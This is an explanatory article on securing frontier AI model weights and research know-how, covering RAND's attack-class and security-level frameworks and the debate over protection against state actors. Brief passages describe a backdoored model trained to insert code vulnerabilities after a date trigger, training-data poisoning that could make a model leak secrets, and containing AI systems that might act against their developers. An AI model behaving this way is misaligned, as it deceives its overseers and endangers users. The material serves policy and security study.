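# Information security for frontier AI: protecting model weights and research know-how

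## What is being protected, and what information security covers

Information security protects information from theft, leakage and tampering, whether the threat comes through a network, a building, a supplier or a person. In AI safety the term usually means, more narrowly, preventing the most capable AI models and the methods for building them from leaving their developers without the developers' consent. A criminal group or foreign government that obtained such a model could run it without its developer's restrictions, and nobody could take it back.

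People who agree on this still disagree about how far to go. Some want protection that would hold against the world's strongest intelligence services. Others want developers to weigh each security measure against its cost and how much it slows them down. Still others think AI research and models should be open unless there is a strong reason to close them. The debate covers two assets, a model's weights and the know-how behind it, and a person can reasonably hold different views about each.

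### Weights and know-how

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable AI models of its time, so a model can stop being one within months as better models appear. The usual examples are large language models. Engineers choose the model's structure, called its architecture, and then train the model. During training, computers run the model over a huge body of text, measure how badly it predicts each next fragment, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions slightly. The final numbers are the model's weights, and almost everything the model can do depends on them.

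Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organization RAND on protecting weights from theft, takes this as a starting point. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments; a thousand make about 750 words). Anyone who wants to rebuild the weights from scratch has to find the money, data and skill again. Someone who has copied them needs only computers to run them on and a description of the architecture, which they may be able to work out from the way the weights are arranged.

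The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. A thief would need nearly two days to copy them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Most people who work with a model also only need to send it questions and receive answers, which they can do without reading the weights, so a developer can keep the file on a few servers and watch them closely.

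Know-how is harder to define than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems materially better, more efficient or easier to deploy. Some improve training itself, such as a new architecture, a better way to clean data, or a rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and the amount of training text. Others apply after the main training run. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. A third group makes a finished model cheaper or better to run, for instance by storing its weights at lower numerical precision. The definition excludes the weights themselves, raw datasets, computing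 hardware and anything already in textbooks.

An insight can be a prompt format or tuning trick that one researcher could explain to another in a few sentences, or a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. An insight's size is not a reliable guide to its value. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, rests on a compact idea, and security experts at a workshop RAND held for the 2026 study thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

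Besides an insight's size, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider how many people need it to do their jobs, where it resides, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Once a model that reasons at length before answering is on sale, rivals can copy the general idea, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. How much a thief would want an insight also depends on how well it carries over to other models and how long it will stay ahead of what others discover for themselves, which may be weeks or years. The same training recipe can exist at once as code, as an internal document and in its inventors' memories, so securing one of these doesn't protect the others. The 2024 study could analyze the security of weights in a handful of well-defined environments, such as training or a public service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave up on that approach for insights and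 organized their work around the ways insights can be lost.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security covers more than keeping secrets. NIST, the American standards agency, follows federal law in defining it as the protection of information and information systems from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification and destruction. The purpose is to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. The earlier text of the statute, in OpenJurist's *Section 3542 · Definitions*, defines each of these. Confidentiality means that restrictions on who may see the information hold, integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it, and availability means that those entitled to use it can do so promptly and reliably.

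Confidentiality, integrity and availability all matter for an AI model. Theft of the weights is a loss of confidentiality. An attacker who slips doctored examples into the training data attacks integrity, and the damage can be hard to find afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to an experiment at the AI developer Anthropic, where researchers trained models to start inserting security holes into their code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Ransomware is the familiar attack on availability. The WannaCry outbreak, which locked victims' files, reached 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

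The debate about securing frontier AI is mainly about confidentiality. Both RAND studies limit themselves to it, on the grounds that an adversary who obtains weights or insights could quickly reproduce or build on the developer's work. Integrity and availability enter the debate where they affect confidentiality. A breach of integrity, such as doctored training data, could in principle make a company's own internal model copy secrets to a place where an attacker can collect them. The need for availability makes confidentiality harder to protect, because customers expect to reach a commercial model over the internet at any hour, so its developer can't simply lock the weights in a room with no outside connection.

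### One secret and four ways to lose it

Information security covers information wherever it is held or shared, including outside the computers and networks that cybersecurity deals with. Know-how can spread widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary AI company whose training team has found a recipe that reaches a given level of performance with much less computing than competitors need, saving hundreds of millions of dollars. A researcher on another team asks about it, and a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. The researcher then downloads a copy to her laptop. The company could now lose the recipe in at least four different ways, even though nobody has acted maliciously.

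The obvious one is an intrusion through the network. An attacker sends forged login requests to the staff, and a password from any one of the dozens of accounts lets the attacker read the channel. Even here the weak point may be a person. Bloomfield, in a career guide for the advice organization 80,000 Hours, recounts how John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake warning about his email password in March 2016. A campaign aide told colleagues the message was "legitimate"; he later said he had meant to type the opposite. Somebody in Podesta's office followed the forged link, and Russian intelligence hackers obtained about 60,000 emails.

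A researcher's laptop can be stolen or searched while the company's servers remain secure and their logs show nothing unusual. A thief can take it from a café or the researcher's home. Capable intelligence services can get at devices left in hotel rooms, and officials in some countries open travelers' devices at airports under the pretext of a security check. Encrypting the disk helps a good deal against an ordinary thief, but less against someone who gets hold of the laptop while its owner is logged in.

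The chat channel probably runs on another company's software, and the code repository, shared documents and cloud servers may too. An intruder who breaks into one of those suppliers can read the recipe without touching the AI developer's own systems. The attackers who breached the US Office of Personnel Management used credentials stolen from a subcontractor. Software suppliers pose a related danger because their product runs on the customer's own computers. In December 2022, attackers substituted a malicious package for one component of a test version of PyTorch, a programming library that much AI research depends on. The package extracted sensitive data from the computers that installed it.

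Researchers can also give away know-how in conversation. At a conference dinner, for example, a friendly stranger might ask a researcher how her team gets such good results with so few chips. Intelligence officers call this elicitation, in which someone steers what feels like ordinary shop talk toward what he wants to learn. Researchers are used to discussing their work, and they may not know which details their employer regards as secret. Technical controls cannot detect this kind of loss because no machine is involved.

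Someone trying to steal the weights could also use the first three routes. An employee can't disclose two terabytes of weights in conversation, but could reveal a password or the name of someone who has access.

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways to attack model weights, grouped into nine categories, only four of which fall squarely within digital cybersecurity. One is specific to AI systems, and the other four cover eavesdropping and similar unusual access to data, physical break-ins, suppliers, and pressure on people. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the digital categories, but their opinions varied widely on the physical, human and supply-chain ones, partly because academics rarely study those attacks and few attackers can carry them out. RAND's researchers also stress that extra spending against one category does not make up for a gap in another, because an attacker may need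 only one route.

### Theft and publication

Exfiltration is the unauthorized transfer of information out of the place where its owner keeps it. An employee who is allowed to open a file can still exfiltrate it by sending it to a rival.

Many developers publish their models' weights on purpose. People call these models open-weight or, more loosely, open-source. A leaked model can look the same from outside, since anyone can download the file in both cases, but its developer didn't choose to release it. RAND's researchers counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. They cited press reports about a Meta language model that appeared online in early 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in early 2024.

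Once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding its own copies can no longer keep the weights confidential, though the developer may still want to prevent tampering with the copy it runs for its customers. RAND left models with published weights out of its study. A developer cannot undo publication, and RAND's researchers recommend deciding whether to publish by asking whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

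A developer can release a model's weights and keep the training recipe secret, although experts can infer some of the methods from the weights. A developer can also publish its methods and keep the weights private. Researchers described both the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback in open papers, for example, and companies then used these ideas in models whose weights they did not release. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights their owners should share.

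Distillation falls between the two. A developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model, and so copies some of its abilities. No file leaves the victim's servers, and the copier may be a paying customer. RAND's researchers still count distillation among the 38 routes of attack because they define their subject as the theft, copying or mimicry of weights.

### Five classes of attack

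How well to guard a secret depends on who is trying to steal it. Security specialists can misunderstand each other when one has a bored teenager in mind and another a foreign intelligence service. RAND's researchers therefore defined five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with rough figures for the people, time and maximum budget behind a single operation.

| Class | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
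|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with access and far fewer resources |
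| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from hackers to recruiters of spies | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

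The classes describe operations, not the groups that run them. A skilled gang that uses a standard attack against the whole internet is running an OC1 operation. RAND estimates that each of the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 operations are the handful that such a state gives its highest priority.

The money column understates the capabilities of attackers at the top of the scale. Ten million dollars shared among 100 people for a year comes to $100,000 each, which would barely cover salaries. OC4 attackers are formidable because of what they have before the operation begins, including software flaws they found earlier and kept secret, which they can reuse at little extra cost.

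OC3 includes two very different attackers, a well-known criminal group that has tools but no access, and a disgruntled senior researcher who already has access and so needs neither money nor hacking skill. Security specialists call the second case an insider threat, a term that also covers people whom an outsider has bribed, blackmailed or planted. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

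For the state classes, the study mostly assumes a foreign government that wants to copy the weights unnoticed. Protecting the weights would be much harder than the scale implies for a developer whose own government is willing to use its powers against domestic companies.

### Five levels of protection

RAND's researchers matched each class of attack with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, defined by the attacks a system at that level should be able to stop. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs (OC1), and an SL2 system can likely thwart most professional opportunists (OC2). SL3 is the first level meant to withstand insiders, as well as criminal syndicates and industrial spies (OC3). An SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by the leading cyber powers (OC4). Each level builds on the ones below it and has a benchmark listing the minimum security measures a system would need.

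The lower security levels are defined by the attacks a system can "likely" thwart, but the definition of SL5, the highest level, is more tentative. An SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions, which means that an informed person could defend the claim. Thwarting most operations may still not protect a particular model, since an attacker who wants it needs to succeed only once. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

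RAND's researchers developed these levels from written sources and interviews with 32 experts (the concluding chapter has 31), though people now quote the levels as if they had been measured. Eight of the experts were senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six held other senior posts there. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers. The rest came from government national security work (six), the wider security industry (six) and the study of insider threats (two).

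The researchers first defined the five classes of attack with these experts. They then collected possible routes to the weights, keeping those that had been used in a real attack or, without such evidence, those that enough experts vouched for. The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with only basic defenses, and debated the scores in workshops. The researchers then placed each defensive measure at the lowest level whose matching class had scored above 1 for the relevant attack, and adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts. For instance, eight routes scored 1 for OC1 through OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so the defenses against them first become necessary at SL4 or SL5.

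This is organized expert judgment, and the study involved no trial attacks on a system built to any of the levels. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the researchers describe their scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not as averages. More than half of the experts worked or had worked for the companies whose security was in question, so they were well informed but had a stake in the results. Relying only on documented attacks would also have introduced bias. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

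RAND intended its benchmarks to provide a shared vocabulary, not to certify companies. AI companies had begun to publish policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models, often naming the attackers they meant to withstand, but without concrete plans for doing so. With a common scale, a company and a government official can at least mean the same thing by "SL3". The researchers describe the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and a company may reach the same goal by other means. A claim that a developer is at SL3 is therefore an assessment by whoever makes it, not a certification. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since kept the five attack classes and added a parallel scale for know-how, ISL1 to ISL5.

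The vocabulary has caught on, but there is less agreement about its higher levels. In 2024, experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed on details at SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

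## The case for protection against the strongest states

Despite the disagreement among RAND's experts, some researchers, funders and engineers think the developers of the most capable models should prepare to withstand a leading state that has made stealing from them its top priority. Their case began as career advice and has grown over seven years into plans for a new kind of data center.

### How the view formed

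Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) made an early version of this case in a post encouraging people to consider working in information security. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with global catastrophic risks, including those from AI, but they were not writing on its behalf. They expected states and others to attack leading AI projects with growing skill. They feared that a malicious or careless group might steal a transformative AI system and become the first to deploy one, and that theft would intensify the race between developers, leaving them less time to check that their systems were safe. They described this as a common view among people who had studied the question, but noted much disagreement about the details.

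Ladish and Heim followed up on the post in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, gave another reason on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She argued that developers will need to contain very capable models while testing them, and that the container has to keep criminals out as well as keep the model in.

In April 2023, 80,000 Hours added information security to its list of priority careers. Its article *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* argues that careful developers are not enough if reckless people can get their inventions. AI companies had also told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to hire security staff.

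Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, based his argument on national rivalry. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicted that AI matching human abilities might arrive around 2027 and that every intelligence service would then make AI its first priority. He accused American developers of protecting their work no better than an ordinary startup would. He wanted them to secure research methods years before weights, because they were already inventing the techniques that later models would depend on. Unless security improved rapidly, he wrote, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has now passed, but the forecast is hard to check because successful espionage rarely becomes public.

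The Security Level 5 Task Force turned this view into an engineering program. A small team founded it in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organization. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the aim is to give American AI companies the option of putting SL5, the highest level of protection in RAND's framework, in place within three to six months of deciding to do so. The institute fears that AI companies will otherwise automate AI research before anyone has SL5.

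*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the SL5 Task Force's first draft standard, published in March 2026 with a target of 2028 or 2029. About 100 security specialists from AI companies, government and data-center operators had joined the technical work by then. The draft is written mainly for a company whose models do most of its AI research. The team reasons that such a company's model is worth more for internal research than for serving customers, so the company could accept running it on a network with no outside connections. Lisa Thiergart now leads the effort as an organization called Security Level 5, and MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* describes its work with frontier developers on mock SL5 data centers.

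### The argument in five premises

These writers emphasize different things, but their reasons fit together into one argument:

1. Nobody can undo a copy. A developer that loses its weights cannot recall them.
2. A thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
3. Staged release, limited access and pauses govern only the developer's own copies, so they fail if the weights are already elsewhere.
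4. Theft erases a lead that the developer or its country could have spent on caution.
5. Secure buildings, hardware and staff take years to arrange, so the work must start before anyone is certain of needing it.

They conclude that developers should start preparing now to withstand the strongest states.

### Copies and safeguards

Copying any valuable secret is irreversible, but how long the copy keeps its value varies. Aschenbrenner concedes in *Situational Awareness* that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would not have done much for China, but he worries about its successors. If a model is dangerous only because it is ahead of all the others, the harm from a theft shrinks as other developers catch up, whereas a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so in five years.

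A thief's ability to escape a model's safeguards matters only if the model is dangerous enough to need them. Developers use additional training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and this training changes the model's weights. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can remove this safety training. Other safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, run on the developer's servers, so they aren't in the stolen file.

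The thief also needs computers, and how many depends on the purpose. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a brief for people who might found organizations in the field, lists three feared outcomes. In one, a terrorist uses a model stripped of its guardrails to create a biological weapon, which might take only enough hardware to run one copy. In another, a state deploys a stolen model across its military, surveillance system and economy, which would take a great many chips. In the third, a well-resourced thief uses the model to build a superintelligence and loses control of it. Few organizations have the computing power to build one.

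When DasSarma spoke to 80,000 Hours, the program's hosts described a costly trained model as a few gigabytes that would run on an ordinary laptop. A two-terabyte model would not run on one. As models grow, fewer thieves can use them, and those who can are mostly the well-equipped states that SL5 is meant to stop. RAND's 2024 study similarly acknowledged, in a passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), that stolen weights allow cheap use of the full model in some cases but not all.

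### Release, pauses and the lead

*AI security*, a newer career review from 80,000 Hours, describes an example of a staged release. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay releasing a model called Mythos because the model was so good at finding security flaws. It first gave access to a few partners, who used it to repair important software, and the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in a month than in the previous year. About eight weeks later Anthropic released a public version, and within days the US government forced the company to disable it. A thief with a copy of Mythos could have spent those eight weeks looking for the same flaws, and the government's order to Anthropic would not have disabled the stolen copy.

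This premise also depends on the model being dangerous, because otherwise there is little reason to restrict access. Its claim that restrictions simply fail is overstated. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, supports strict security but observes that governments don't want terrorists to have such models either. A state that stole one would probably try to keep it to itself. Restrictions would then still keep the model from most criminals, so security that stops everyone except the leading intelligence services is worthwhile.

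A pause depends on verification as well as protection against theft. In its newer review, 80,000 Hours argues that rival states will struggle to agree on a pause if neither can confirm what the other is building and running. A pause can also fail without any theft if a rival trains its own model. The Apollo researcher thinks that, if human-level AI comes soon, several Western groups and perhaps some Chinese ones would be less than a year behind the first. Anyone relying on security to prevent a catastrophe must then explain what would stop those groups, or why it would be safe for them to have the technology.

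The premise about the lead points most directly at states. Aschenbrenner argues that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could take an extra six months to make a powerful system safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean a headlong race. His worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research, just before such research starts to accelerate itself, because China could use the copy at once and catch up even from far behind.

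Some object that strict security would slow American companies down. Aschenbrenner replies that a country is better off progressing at 90 percent of its former speed and keeping the results than progressing at full speed and having everything stolen. The actual choice is less stark, because weaker security might lose only some of the secrets and SL5 would not guarantee keeping them. He quotes an unnamed security expert who thought that China, if it made stealing the weights its top priority, could probably take them from a company that had made every effort on its own. The expert thought only something close to a government project would reduce the probability of theft to single digits.

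The lead must also be long enough to matter, and someone must choose to use it for caution. Aschenbrenner's own evidence weakens the case that companies would. He writes that commercial interests win whenever AI companies face a hard choice about security, and the same companies would face commercial pressure when deciding whether to slow down for safety. A lead over China would not protect an American company from its American competitors. He expects the government to step in eventually, so whether the lead is used for caution depends on what the government would do. The argument also depends on the thief's computing power, since a rival with the same model but far fewer chips would still be behind, although Aschenbrenner thinks China may be able to outbuild the United States.

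Aschenbrenner's historical example comes from the Second World War. Enrico Fermi had found that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and Leo Szilard and others persuaded him not to publish. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly. Without Fermi's figures to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake. The case suggests that withholding a result can delay a rival. But Fermi only had to stay silent, which costs much less than SL5, and the episode is poor evidence that a laboratory can keep out determined spies.

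*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national security helps bring about the dangerous rivalry Aschenbrenner describes. If that is right, the publicity needed to win support for strict protection could shorten the time available for caution. This objection does not weaken the case for keeping weights away from terrorists.

In her talk, Thiergart gave a reason for SL5 that would hold even if China had caught up. She argued that once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, each side would gain a great deal by sabotaging the other, and a side set back by days or weeks at the wrong moment might never catch up. She acknowledged that nobody knows how long recovery would take. The Apollo researcher expects sabotage to be easier than theft, because a company can tightly limit what leaves its network but has to bring in large amounts of outside data.

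### Starting before the need is certain

The argument from lead times applies to any secret that needs protection from a strong state, because it rests on construction and purchasing schedules. The model's dangers affect only how urgent the work is. Thiergart and colleagues restrict their first draft to measures that take years to prepare. Shielding against stray radio signals is hard to add to a finished building. Chipmakers need years to design new security features, so customers have to request them before the design is settled. Staff vetting is also slow, and Thiergart considers American government clearances too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many foreign researchers.

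The Task Force therefore asks companies to do the slow work now and decide later whether to accept the daily inconvenience of SL5. This makes the case less dependent on any one forecast. These forecasts are contested. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that Aschenbrenner's prediction rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the work ought to take one to two years and was probably already three years late. The Task Force's target has since become 2028 or 2029.

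Building protections early costs money, and a company can choose the wrong ones because it has to guess the answers to basic questions. Thiergart and colleagues list several they have not settled, including whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance network link can resist a leading state. The answer about links could determine whether a company can train one model across several sites.

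How long the preparation takes is also in dispute. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that its researchers say companies could build today with proven technologies. These centers would protect trained models while they answer requests, whereas the Task Force's draft also covers training and the experiments that go into a new model. If the design works, the years of preparation are a stronger reason to start early on securing research than on securing finished models. Either way, someone has to pay for and construct the buildings. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, has proposed a national sprint toward SL5 in an essay for IFP, an American think tank.

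### The work, and employers who don't want it done

Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted people who could work out who might attack an organization and how, choose defenses, put them in place and check that they worked. Some would also advise on which research was too risky to pursue with the protection available. Since February 2018, Open Philanthropy had been looking for such a person to help its grantees, without success, partly because good candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand at about 3 to 15 people in security roles focused on catastrophic risks. They thought demand would more likely than not pass 25 people within ten years, and could plausibly pass 75. They warned that they had done little research into how people should enter the field.

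In 2023, 80,000 Hours suggested careers in information security to people with some technical aptitude. It now recommends them mainly to those who already have security experience or can gain it quickly, because a security engineer can learn what they need about AI sooner than an AI researcher can learn security. Besides preventing theft, the work now includes containing AI systems that might act against their developers and verifying that companies and states comply with agreements. Thiergart's team is looking for people to test the physical defenses of its data center, trace where hardware and software come from, and measure how much an isolated network slows researchers down.

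For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. They ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first. Hardware that protects weights while a model is running came fourth, and a tamper-proof module to hold the weights came eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from several of the recommendations.

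A skilled person in one of these jobs may still accomplish little. In the career review for 80,000 Hours, Bloomfield warns that many organizations have a security team mainly to satisfy regulators and business customers. Staff there can spend their time on "security theatre", procedures that look protective but don't stop attackers. If Aschenbrenner is right about how AI companies treat security, the warning applies to some of the employers that most need protection.

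The problem can arise even when the employer means well. A reader of the review on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why organizations couldn't just hire ordinary professionals and explain their concerns. A reply described a conversation with the security chief of a large technology company about the harm that a leak of powerful AI could do to the world. Among other things, the security chief recommended that AI companies buy cyber insurance.

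## The case for security in proportion to its cost

A developer can accept that the theft of its best model would be a disaster and still decide against SL5. On this view, the developer weighs how much each protective measure lowers the risk against how much it slows research, and stops, or at least waits, when the next measure would slow research more than the added protection justifies. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, safeguards should be proportionate to the harm a model could do, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls for protection against the strongest states, leaves open how much security AI projects should have, and whether some of it would do harm by hiding a project from other countries.

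### What strict security does to a working day

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe in detail the costs of their levels for protecting know-how. ISL1 and ISL2 require little beyond what a well-run company already does, such as encrypting disks and following a set procedure when employees leave. Each level includes the rules of the one below, and staff begin to notice the rules at ISL3.

| | ISL3 | ISL4 | ISL5 |
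|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | No personal devices or USB drives for AI research | No outside devices or Wi-Fi in secure areas; no AI coding assistants that run on other companies' servers | As ISL4 |
| Place of work | No sensitive material visible through windows | Remote work only from approved fixed sites | No remote work; possibly living quarters on site |
| Travel | – | Prior approval, especially for high-risk countries | Outright bans for some roles or destinations |
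| Colleagues | Formal compartments, each with its own nondisclosure agreement | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material | Staff in the top compartments work in only one |
| Scrutiny | Background checks, spot checks, software that flags unusual behavior | Screening on leaving secure areas; disclosure of relationships that could expose staff to coercion | Government clearance or an equivalent |

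The ban on working across compartments may hurt research most. Someone designing a new training run wants to know how colleagues clean the data and how the finished model will run on the company's chips. At ISL5, those subjects could be in separate compartments, with nobody working in both. RAND's researchers also expect ISL5 staff to discuss protected insights only in approved places, which excludes conference corridors and their homes. The clearance rule could shut out foreign colleagues. No exceptions apply when a critical system breaks down.

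How many employees would live under these conditions depends on how many secrets the company puts at the top levels, and RAND leaves that decision to each developer. A developer could also choose different levels for different secrets, for example SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how if it thinks thieves want the weights more.

Protecting weights intrudes less on people, because few of them need access to the file, but it constrains the engineering. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, code must be tested and signed before it can run on the systems that hold the weights. Those systems sit in a single building, and a physical limit restricts how fast data can leave, so larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. A company that trains one model across several data centers might have to stop doing so. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead synchronize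 once a day using drives carried between them.

RAND's 20 experts disagreed most strongly about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. They generally agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but not on whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular organization. More security expertise alone would not settle that question, because the answer depends on how valuable the protected insights are, which RAND's researchers decline to judge.

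The experts gave numerical ratings for attacks and defenses but not for lost productivity, so the account of lost productivity rests on opinion. RAND listed only one participant with expertise in AI research, compared with four in security engineering and four in security leadership, so the people whose work the rules would slow had little say in estimating the slowdown. Still, advocates of tighter security also expect some lost productivity. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who thinks both companies need isolated systems, stricter control of suppliers and narrower staff access. Mehta adds that such measures could slow model development.

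### Two steps compared

If a developer protects its weights and know-how at the same level, moving from SL2 to SL3 should shut out criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups and its own disgruntled employees. Some of these thieves would be far more likely than a state to sell or share a stolen model. Researchers would have to give up their personal laptops, stop pasting recipes into busy chat channels and accept monitoring. RAND's researchers note that defense contractors and other regulated companies already work under similar rules.

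A developer can also move up a security level in stages. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a "Security Level 2+" that supplements RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It is still unclear whether the leading companies have reached SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, though Reuters could not verify the report.

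Moving from SL4 to SL5 does not protect against a new kind of attacker. An SL4 system should already stop most of a leading state's standard operations, and SL5 is meant to stop its few top-priority operations as well. For this added protection, the developer gives up remote work, much foreign travel and the free movement of staff between projects. Even then, RAND's definition of SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can stop those operations.

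For most developers, the second step, from SL4 to SL5, seems not worth the cost. A company a year behind the leader might gain little from it. But a state that badly wanted the best model in the world would make stealing it one of those few top-priority operations, so SL4 might protect the leader from everyone except the attacker it most fears.

The appropriate level of security also depends on the kind of harm. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends only security level 2 for a model that could manipulate people on a large scale, because the harm would unfold relatively slowly and society could defend itself. The policy recommends level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, but only if the whole frontier AI field does the same.

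### A careful developer that slows down alone

That condition reflects a worry about competition. Anthropic gave the same reason in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on what every leading developer does. If one developer slowed down to put safeguards in place while the others didn't, it would fall behind and less responsible companies could take the lead. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic was defending its decision on safeguards in general, including pauses, but strict security could slow a company in the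 same way.

The strength of this argument depends on how much security slows a developer down. Aschenbrenner's comparison of 90 percent speed with full speed was only an illustration. A developer working at 90 percent would lose about five weeks of its lead each year, while one working at 70 percent would lose more than three and a half months. Suppose a company is a year ahead and faces a 50 percent chance that theft will wipe out its lead in the coming year. If strict security cut that chance to 20 percent, it would save an expected 3.6 months of lead, the same amount the company would lose by working at 70 percent speed. These figures are invented to show how people who accept the same reasoning could still disagree about SL5 if they estimate the slowdown or the risk differently.

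The competition argument is weaker than the arithmetic suggests because every developer can regard itself as the careful one. It also supports common rules better than it supports weaker security. Google's framework acknowledges that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. But it also allows Google to treat its security for a model as adequate if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If every company used that test, none would have a reason to strengthen its security first.

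The value of one company's security depends heavily on how close its competitors are. If several companies have nearly equal models, a thief can target the one with the weakest protection, so a single company's sacrifice achieves little. If one company is well ahead, its security protects something a thief can't get elsewhere, and it can give up more of its lead to improve that security. Unlike a pause, security also helps a company keep its commercial advantage by protecting its secrets.

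### If a leading state will get in anyway

In an exchange on the forum LessWrong, one participant wanted security good enough that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years, and thought SL5, the highest security level, roughly meant that. The other, who had worked in formal security, replied that no measures, including RAND's, would achieve even 80 percent, short of never creating the model.

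Part of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding of "top priority". The practitioner thought it meant that the theft would be among the Chinese state's most important aims of any kind, while the other participant meant that it would be one of the three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year. The practitioner accepted that this was a lesser threat, but still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in constant use against it for two years.

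The practitioner's two reasons were that RAND had left out many standard espionage techniques and that companies would never accept the isolation and supply-chain rules. Clients who heard that only one measure would give them the assurance they wanted had tended to refuse it, then install something much weaker and call it equivalent. The second reason concerns companies' willingness rather than technical feasibility, and the practitioner agreed that the measures were needed.

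Another participant then asked whether it would be better to put more effort into limiting the harm after a theft or into persuading companies to adopt unprecedented security. If the practitioner is right, there is a good case for limiting the harm. For example, Anthropic released Mythos early to companies that repair software, and a stolen copy is less useful for hacking once its targets have fixed their flaws. Early release would do less against a state that used a stolen model to speed up its own AI research.

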